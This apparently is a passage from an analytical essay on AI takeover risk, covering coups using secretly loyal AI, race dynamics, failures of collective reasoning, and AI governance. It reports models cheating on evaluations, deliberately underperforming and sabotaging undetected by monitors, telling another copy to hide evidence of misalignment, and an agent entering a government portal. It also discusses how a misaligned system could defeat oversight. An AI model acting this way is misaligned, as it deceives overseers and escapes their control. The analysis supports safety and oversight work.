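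Security creates a similar difficulty, because measures against spies can also keep out researchers. A company can reduce this problem by letting outsiders test a model without giving them a copy. It can also publish what the model can do and why it considers the model safe, without explaining how to build it.

### Coups with AI that may not obey

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on people who use AI to take over a country. Besides replacing human supporters with obedient AI, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons.

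Someone could also build AI that is secretly loyal to them while seeming to serve the public. For example, a chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI could tell it to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build it into the one after, and eventually the army would start using the company's systems. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them.

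To keep the loyalty secret, the chief executive would probably have to deny auditors access to the models, hide the training records and get rid of anyone who might talk. Those auditors, records and employees could also have revealed goals that the AI had picked up by accident. He would be training the AI to deceive anyone who inspected it, and he would have no independent way to check whether it was deceiving him too.

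Someone who wants absolute power may be willing to take that chance. Suppose he values absolute power at 1, losing control of the AI at 0, and life without a coup at 0.3. If nothing else can go wrong, he will attempt a coup if the chance of losing control is below 70 per cent. Someone who values life without a coup at 0.95 would accept a chance of no more than 5 per cent.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that fear of misalignment could deter people from using AI to seize power, since the AI might turn on them. Publicising evidence of misalignment could therefore help prevent coups, if potential plotters believe it.

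In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that summarises the report, one reader argued that a successful coup might protect humanity from AI takeover by ending the competition that causes most of the risk. Another reader agreed that less risk would probably remain after a successful coup, but thought this was partly because the AI would have passed up a chance to take power for itself and handed it to a human instead. A coup attempt could make AI takeover very easy, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't ask many humans to watch it.

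In an example with invented numbers, there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned. Without a coup, overseers catch half of all misaligned systems in time, so the risk of AI takeover is 15 per cent. In a coup attempt there are no overseers, so the risk is 30 per cent. In the other 70 per cent of attempts, the AI obeys and the plotter becomes dictator. Anyone who looked only at successful coups would see no AI takeovers, even though attempting a coup doubled the risk.

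This leaves out the later takeovers that a dictator might prevent. Without a coup, in the 85 per cent of futures where the first system does not take over, a later one still could. If the dictator could remove all of that later risk, the coup attempt would reduce the total risk of AI takeover whenever the later risk was above about 18 per cent, because 15 + 0.85 × 18 is about 30.

But a coup in one country wouldn't end an international race unless that country was far ahead, and the dictator might keep building more powerful AI. One commenter pointed out that a misaligned system might also leave him in office for a while because he was useful to it. Even if everything went as he planned and AI takeover was avoided, the result would be a dictatorship that might never end.

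Many measures work against both dangers. Examples in the forum post include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, monitoring what they do, being open about their capabilities, and securing their training against tampering. Other measures may involve a trade-off. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Such a system would be harder to use in a coup, but also harder to correct if it had learned the wrong principles.

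### How races concentrate power, and the reverse

Choosing between a race and concentrated power may not be possible, because each can lead to the other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself quickly enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a more gradual route, in which organisations with better AI gain influence over everyone else by using it to turn public opinion against their opponents and to make favourable deals. AI also replaces employees of those organisations who might have opposed a seizure of power.

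Fear of a rival can also lead a government to centralise AI development. In an invented scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, an American company automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, do the same within months. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council. The company gets three of the nine seats and provides the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president later proposes blocking the company's merger with another AI firm, the council's economic models forecast that China will overtake the United States, and the proposal fails.

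In this scenario the AI secretly serves the company. A misaligned AI in the same position could serve its own goals instead, and the council would find that just as hard to notice.

Concentration can also make a race worse. If everyone expects the winner to control everything, losing becomes much more frightening, so each competitor has reason to take more risks. 80,000 Hours also warns that people may scramble to seize power because they think others are about to. So even if a world with one secure AI project would be safer than a world with several, trying to reach it might be too dangerous to be worthwhile. 80,000 Hours considers the overall effect of concentration on other AI risks unclear.

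Competition won't necessarily end with a single project. The rising cost of training favours fewer developers, but Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two. Governments could also limit how far ahead the leader gets, for example by making it sell competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would make losing the race less frightening, but it would also shorten the lead that a careful company could use to work on safety.

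### Three cases

The following example compares a careful project that has a year's lead, three companies that are level with each other, and a reckless project that is far ahead. In this example, a project that builds a misaligned system avoids disaster only if someone notices the problem and the project then holds the system back. All the figures are invented, and the result for the three companies depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

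| | System is misaligned | Someone notices | Project then holds it back | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful project with a year's lead | 20% | 60% | 90% | 9% |
| Three level companies (figures for each) | 30% | 70% | 50% | 20% each, 20–48% in total |
| Reckless leader | 40% | 30% | 20% | 38% |

The three companies' combined risk is 20 per cent if they all fail in exactly the same cases and 48 per cent if their failures are independent. The true figure is probably in between, since AI companies use similar methods but don't make identical decisions. Merging them into the careful project reduces the risk either way. Merging them into the reckless one raises the risk if their failures would have coincided and lowers it if they would have been independent. Even a reckless leader could therefore be less dangerous than several moderately careful competitors, because only one project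 could fail.

The total also assumes that one misaligned system is enough for a takeover. If the other companies' aligned systems could contain it, having three companies would be safer than the table suggests, because a misaligned system would have to deceive or defeat people and AI outside its company as well as inside it. But if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, the other systems would offer little protection.

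Outside scrutiny reduces risk by a larger proportion when a project's leader is careful. If outsiders raise the chance of noticing a problem to 90 per cent, the careful project's risk falls from 9 to 4 per cent, while the reckless project's falls only from 38 to 33 per cent, because its leader usually ignores what they find. If a regulator could also make the reckless project hold back 80 per cent of the systems in which someone had noticed a problem, its risk would fall to 11 per cent. The power to stop a project therefore matters most when its leader is reckless.

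A foreign rival could cancel the benefit of a careful leader. Suppose the merger that created the careful project causes China to catch up. With no lead left, the project now has a 30 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, and when someone notices the problem, it holds the system back only half the time. Its own risk rises to 21 per cent. If the Chinese project is equally dangerous and fails independently, the combined risk is 38 per cent, the same as for the reckless leader.

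Given these results, the case for a merger depends on conditions that nobody can guarantee in advance. A careful leader may resign or be replaced, and a government that promises outside scrutiny may withdraw it once the project becomes powerful. Forethought similarly argues that a single project with a monopoly can break a promise to share its AI, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good services to survive.

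Some arrangements could reduce racing without putting one group in charge of everything. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. In both arrangements, people outside the companies could stop a dangerous system before the companies used it, but the central body would also have to be able to refuse even when the government was in a hurry.

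## How poor collective reasoning lets misaligned systems through

A regulator or a careful executive can refuse to release a dangerous system only if someone finds the danger and the people in charge accept the finding. Collective epistemics is the term for how well a group produces, shares, believes and acts on true information. Each of these is a step that has to work before a company holds back a misaligned system:

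1. Tests, monitoring or accidents produce evidence that the system is misaligned.
2. The people who see the evidence report it to the people who decide.
3. The decision-makers believe it.
4. They act on it by repairing the system, restricting it or not using it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each of the four steps works 80 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have worked. The company then stops 41 per cent of misaligned systems. If 30 per cent of new systems are misaligned, and every one that gets through takes over, the risk of takeover from each new system is about 18 per cent. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, the risk would be about 10 per cent.

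One very weak step can waste the effort put into the others. If managers believe only a fifth of the true warnings that reach them, and the other three steps each still work 80 per cent of the time, the company stops 10 per cent of misaligned systems. A weak step can also weaken earlier steps, since staff who expect managers to ignore a warning may stop looking for problems.

### Evidence with two explanations

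In *Catastrophe through chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, describes how evidence could accumulate without changing anyone's plans. In his scenario, AI agents do several days of useful work on their own, but they also regularly deceive their users and try to switch off safeguards that get in their way. Some of the resulting accidents kill people. Developers reply that self-driving cars have accidents too, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. Hobbhahn thinks they would be right about these agents. Critics are worried about the more capable systems that come next, but no single failure is serious enough to justify stopping.

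This sort of evidence is weak because harmless systems produce it too. Suppose 10 per cent of systems would take over if they could. If 90 per cent of these dangerous systems and 60 per cent of the others cheat on tests, catching a system cheating raises the probability that it is dangerous from 10 to only 14 per cent. An attempt to copy itself to an outside computer would be much stronger evidence. If 20 per cent of dangerous systems and 1 per cent of the others try this during testing, an attempt raises the probability to 69 per cent. However, 80 per cent of dangerous systems would not make such an attempt during testing.

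Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it left those attempts out, it got 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

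METR was partly reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that can recognise a test can behave well during the test, so a good result may show only that it can detect what the testers want.

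The same problem affects attempts to fix a model because, as Carlsmith warned, training may remove a visible fault without removing its cause. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

### Less informative written reasoning

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself while it works on a problem. A model that plans to cheat often writes down the plan first. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI.

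Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

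OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. On its own, this figure could mislead, because flags also fall when a monitor misses more misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks and the monitor catches 80 per cent of those cases, it flags 1.6 per cent of all tasks. If the next model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40 per cent of cases, it flags 0.8 per cent, half as many.

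Some evidence suggests that this doesn't explain the whole improvement. Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its permitted tasks, and testers should be able to judge much of that from its actions. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which people told it to. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages inside innocent-looking text. The results favour OpenAI's conclusion, but they would be more convincing if the company could read Astra's reasoning as well as it could read its predecessor's.

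Competition could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a more efficient design that lets a model do more of its computation internally before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune describes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow how their models reasoned. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. If only one company kept its models' reasoning readable, it would lose some efficiency relative to its rivals, much as a company that slows down alone falls behind in the models of AI races.

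### Warnings that don't reach the people who decide

In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had evidence that launching *Challenger* in cold weather was dangerous, and they advised against it. Their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' objections. People one level below those officials did know.

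An AI company could fail in the same way, especially if secrecy keeps most of its staff from seeing the evidence. Outside evaluators can also raise a warning, but companies can control what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

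OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour that only its own staff had seen. This reporting worked because the company chose to cooperate, and a company with something worse to disclose would have more reason to refuse.

AI may increasingly do the reporting itself. When thousands of agents work at once, people can't read everything they produce, so companies use other AI systems to pick out the cases a person should see. If those systems miss or withhold a problem, the people in charge won't know to ask about it. OpenAI's incidents included attempts by its model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR doesn't treat this as a sign that the model was close to escaping control, but such behaviour would defeat monitoring at a company that uses copies of a model to watch it.

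### How easily AI changes people's minds

Decision-makers who receive a warning may not believe it. In 2020, when chatbots were still poor at conversation, Kokotajlo argued that AI persuasion tools could make such disbelief more common. He expected the tools to improve gradually and people's defences to improve too, so collective reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. But he thought even a small decline would make society slower to notice and solve problems, including those in AI safety. He argued that a decline only among people working on AI safety would do almost as much damage. He gave a 5 per cent chance that this problem would matter more than alignment.

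In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point on that scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the change.

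The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims may have been a by-product, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and they get more of them wrong as the number grows.

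*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders, who could win cash prizes, across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how much opinions on UK policy issues changed, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
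|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

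Participants were so bad at noticing false claims that their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. The AI could change what people did as well as what they thought. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised an average of 21 pence more than a neutral chat did, and professional fundraisers raised 7 pence more than the neutral chat.

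But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

These participants were chatting with a stranger about public policy, whereas an engineer who checks an AI system has colleagues, records and time to verify its claims. Knowledge also seems to protect people somewhat. The AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. An engineer might be harder to persuade than either group, but no one has tested this. However, an engineer may consult AI every day, and a decision to deploy may take only a week, so the fading matters less than it would in an election campaign.

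The result with short, slow messages suggests that, as a precaution, a company could limit how much a system may write in defence of its own safety and give reviewers time to check each claim. Decisions would then take longer, and a company in a close race will be tempted to avoid the delay.

### Flattery and convenient conclusions

AI advisers could also distort beliefs without arguing for anything. Developers train many systems partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If an executive who hopes to launch a model next week asks such a system whether the safety tests look good enough, it may tell him they do because that is the answer he wants.

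In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. The testers had reported their concern, and the company gave it too little weight. The tests OpenAI relied on didn't measure flattery, so the company was weighing a vague warning from a few people against precise, favourable numbers. The signs that a system has dangerous goals could be just as vague.

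People also reach convenient conclusions without help from AI. Hobbhahn expects the leaders of AI companies to believe, perhaps because it suits them, that nobody else should reach AGI first. This belief is hard to correct with evidence about the company's own system, because a leader can accept that the system is risky and still think a rival's would be worse.

### Knowing the danger and going ahead

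Better information prevents a bad deployment only if ignorance would have caused it. In Tan's model, both developers know exactly how likely a catastrophe is, and each deploys anyway because it expects the other to, so telling them about the danger would not change their decisions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down when they recognise that the danger is high, so an accurate warning can stop the race. Improving collective reasoning therefore helps most where developers can see each other's restraint and respond to it.

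Hobbhahn's scenario contains a failure of both kinds. Most people involved understand the situation is dangerous, but nobody is sure who is responsible for stopping it. Companies say they had to keep up with another country, and officials say the military would never have let them stop.

Speed makes it even harder to turn a belief into a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They quote his brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". If AI progress speeds up and human deliberation doesn't, people may have only a day to check a warning that would have been good enough if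 they'd had a month.

### Mistaken beliefs about rivals

Decision-makers can also be wrong about each other. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the US estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the "missile gap" turned out to favour the United States. The Kennedy administration still went on to plan 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the earlier mistake.

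Katzke and Futerman's payoffs show how such a mistake could start an AI race. With those payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if a country thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. If two countries are both willing to hold back but each puts that likelihood at only 5 per cent, both race and end up with a tenth of what they could have had. Each then sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its estimate.

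Talk of a race could therefore do harm even where there isn't much of one yet. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both the race narrative and a real race, including the incentive to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. The paper long predates the present competition between AI companies, which is clearly real, but its distinction still matters for the United States and China, because Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has decided to race for superintelligence. An American leader who announces that China has decided to race could help push it to do so.

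Such mistakes are easy to make because AI capabilities are hard to measure. METR had direct access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning, and still got estimates from 11 to more than 270 hours. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less to go on. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, asks whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. That ambiguity may be one cause of the race if countries can't tell how close their rivals are.

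More accurate beliefs won't always slow a race. A country that wrongly thinks its rival is years behind may take its time over safety, and would speed up if it learned the truth. Learning the truth reduces the risk when countries have overestimated how close or determined their rivals are, as the United States did with Soviet missiles, and increases it when they have underestimated them.

### Systems that benefit from confusion

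A misaligned system would have a reason to make collective reasoning worse. It could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, ask other systems to leave things out of their reports, or give its overseers a long, convincing explanation of a suspicious result. Hobbhahn points out that it would also gain by stressing the risks of coming second and encouraging everyone to race. That advice would be hard to recognise as hostile, because many sincere people give it too.

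A misaligned system could get through by defeating just one step. It could keep evidence from appearing, or win the executives' trust so completely that they ignore whatever evidence the staff collect. Separate routes for warnings make this harder. If one chain of people catches 41 per cent of misaligned systems, adding a second, equally good and fully independent chain would raise the total to 65 per cent. The chains would not be independent if both relied on the same AI model to summarise their evidence.

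Deceiving people reliably may also be difficult. Current systems make mistakes at almost everything they do, and a system that has to hide its goals in every conversation will probably slip at some point. If it has a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each conversation, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent conversations. But a slip only exposes the system if someone recognises it as a sign of deception, and in Hobbhahn's scenario people see slips so often that they have stopped being surprised by them.

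Poor collective reasoning can be both a cause of takeover and a result of the misalignment that leads to it. If a system has corrupted its overseers' judgement, their poor judgement should not be counted as an outside cause. But overseers who were careless before the system arrived would be easier to corrupt, and the added risk from their carelessness does count as an effect of poor collective reasoning.

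### Insiders and the public

Voters don't decide whether a company runs a new model, although much of the worry about AI and truth concerns voters, social media and propaganda. Hobbhahn thinks only AI company employees and some people in government and the military would have any influence in his scenario. A few hundred well-informed insiders could, in principle, make good decisions even if public debate went badly wrong.

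This objection is a good reason not to assume that every decline in public reasoning adds to takeover risk. The public can affect the decision only indirectly and slowly, for example by electing governments that regulate AI companies or refuse to. False stories about AI could lead voters to demand either fewer safeguards or more. Insiders' reasoning affects the decision much more directly, and insiders are subject to the same pressures as everyone else. They use AI advisers at least as much as other people do, hear the same talk about rivals, and have more to lose from bad news about their own product.

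No study has yet linked a decline in public reasoning to a decision to deploy a particular AI system. The persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion, and the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra show that some evidence is getting harder to interpret. Neither shows that a company released a dangerous system as a result. Investigators could look for such a link by recording, after each serious incident, who had the relevant evidence beforehand, whom they told and why the evidence didn't change the decision.

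### AI that improves reasoning

AI could also make people reason better, and its overall effect may be positive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI has persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories as well as to adopt them. Some models in their study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Because people can't easily tell which models are accurate, the effect depends a lot on what developers train their models to do.

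MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building AI tools for forming accurate beliefs, making deals and advising decision-makers, and deploying them before AI progress becomes very fast. Such tools could help at each of the four steps. An AI system can read far more records of another system's behaviour than a person can, and can point out where a safety report contradicts the data behind it. It could also help two governments check each other's claims about their progress.

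The tools have to arrive in time and deserve the trust people place in them. AI might speed up research on making AI more capable much more than it speeds up judging whether that is wise, partly because it is easier to train a system on tasks with answers that a computer can check. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a company should take a 5 per cent risk. If the adviser is a copy of the system under review, the company is asking a possibly misaligned system whether it is misaligned. A different model, preferably an older and weaker one or one from another company, would be safer, though it might miss what a cleverer system could hide.

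## What weak institutions fail to stop

An engineer who discovers that a system is dangerous usually can't stop the company from running it. If the executives ignore the warning, only someone with power over them can, such as a regulator, a court or an independent board. To stop a misaligned system, an institution of this kind needs five things:

- It has to learn about the system, and about anything that has gone wrong with it, before the company comes to depend on it.
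- It needs staff who can judge technical evidence without relying on the company's explanation.
- It needs the legal power to make the company wait, repair the system or shut it down.
- It has to act before the system can do serious damage.
- It has to be independent enough to refuse when the company, or its own government, wants it to agree.

The history of thalidomide in the United States shows why all five matter. In 1960, a company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. By law, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were poor. She kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more data, despite the company's repeated complaints. She still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors abroad discovered that it caused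 severe birth defects.

But the FDA had little control over drug trials, and the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. At least 17 American children had birth defects as a result. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

### An accord without penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives no official a power like Kelsey's. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes one page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up a team to make sure the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee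 oversee the results.

These checks should give people inside each company better information. A director who hears about a flaw from an auditor doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's account. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will work out the standards in meetings with each other, and they don't have to publish what the auditors find. Nobody outside a company can order it to stop, and there is no penalty for breaking the accord.

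On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

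Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race even if every company keeps to it, because each can still choose its own speed and gains as much from going faster as it did before. Audits could make safety research more productive, but in his model a faster race would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. Writing the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

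This conclusion depends on what an audit leads to. Gan treats audits as a way to get more or better safety work, and his model leaves out the process of monitoring and oversight. An audit would slow the company down if it found a serious flaw and the board delayed the next training run for three months while staff fixed it. This could happen, because the accord makes board committees responsible for getting problems fixed. But directors who order such a delay know that their rivals haven't agreed to wait.

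Companies may not be free to agree on a slower pace of AI development, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that even their meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. If the government set the pace, companies would probably avoid much of this difficulty.

### Laws with penalties

The European Union has given its regulator much more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

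These powers are strongest once a model is on the market. The Act exempts much of the research and testing before then, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. It isn't clear how far the Commission could regulate a model that an American company ran only on its own computers. This gap matters for cases like the Hugging Face attack. A similar gap let thalidomide reach patients through trials.

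California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, partly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers have to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Officials learn things they would otherwise miss, but the law doesn't let them block a model.

Without prompt reporting, a government may not find out that anything has happened. One of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government only after a delay. A company may have good reason to work out what its agent did before reporting it, and the incident doesn't show that earlier notice would have prevented any harm. But during the delay, the people responsible for the portal depended on OpenAI's judgement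 of how serious the problem was. If an agent had been copying itself to other computers, the chance to stop it might have passed before the government was told.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what it would take to make OpenAI's proposed framework for US federal regulation work. Under the framework, a federal evaluator would test models for severe risks but could not block their release, and a developer could release a model if the evaluator missed its deadline. The FDA had a similar deadline for reviewing drugs before 1962, but it could refuse them. The proposal also depends on agreed tests for loss of control, which don't exist yet.

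### Knowing enough to use the power

A regulator with every legal power could still approve a misaligned system if its staff didn't understand the evidence. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh writes that as of 2025 only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government understood what was going on in AI development. He suggests a joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, that could summon the leaders of AI companies and demand confidential information. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation for now while the government builds the ability to regulate competently if it needs to.

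The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little time needed to prepare. This could be true even if the government is short of experts, because ordering companies to stop takes less expertise than deciding when it is safe to continue. A government that can order a stop but can't judge when to end it may keep the order in place for too long, or lift it as soon as the companies say the problem is gone.

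One way to deal with this is to make developers show that continuing is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a board of technical experts, authorized by Congress to approve or refuse new training runs and any expansion of a system's access. Developers would have to make their safety case at set stages, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The paper is about a single government-backed project, but a similar board could also oversee private companies. The system would stay off if the board's experts weren't convinced, whereas under OpenAI's proposal a release might go ahead even if an evaluator needed more time.

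### Estimates of how much governance matters

Nobody has measured how much takeover risk would fall if institutions were better, but a few people have published guesses. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five futures, each with less political will to deal with the problem than the one before. The table gives Greenblatt's conditions for each.

| Plan | Conditions | Time gained for safety work |
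|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation and a slow, controlled takeoff | 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on alignment | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company works on the risk with limited computing power and minimal support | Less than under Plan C |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

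One researcher judges the risk of takeover to be about 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. The difference of 68 percentage points is not an estimate of what governments alone could achieve, because the plans also differ in how hard developers work on alignment, which a company could change without any new law.

The governments in a Plan A world might also have agreed to cooperate because an early accident frightened everyone, including the developers. Some of the lower risk would then come from the developers' caution and would exist even without a treaty. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

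*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives a worked example of domestic regulation. It considers how a government could control when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. Gan took his 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from this example. Under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. This figure is again a judgement, not the result of an experiment or a model. Gan needed a concrete policy for his own calculations, so he assumed that the regime had the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start.

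How far such a regime lowers the risk, in percentage points, depends on the risk without it. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 per cent requires cutting the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by about 63 per cent. The same proportional cut would lower a risk of 25 per cent by about 15 points, to about 10 per cent, and a risk of 10 per cent by about 6 points, to just under 4 per cent.

The two estimates of 75 per cent are not independent. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists Greenblatt among the people behind the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, so much the same group may have produced both numbers. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were only 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys didn't ask about a rapid takeoff with almost no safety work, so their results don't directly contradict the higher estimates, but few researchers seem to put the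 overall risk as high as 75 per cent.

### Slowing AI down to the speed of government

That scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It describes what the project thinks governments should do, which it also calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is mainly meant to give regulators more time, whereas most proposals are meant to make them faster.

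Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then track down existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of all chips. If either country secretly kept the rest, it would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Neither side has to trust the other. China has a reason to sign because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie.

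Existing companies keep developing AI in these data centres, but only up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, development stops at systems about as capable as the best human experts. For several years these systems work on alignment while people and other AI systems monitor them. The two governments allow superintelligence only once they are confident that alignment works.

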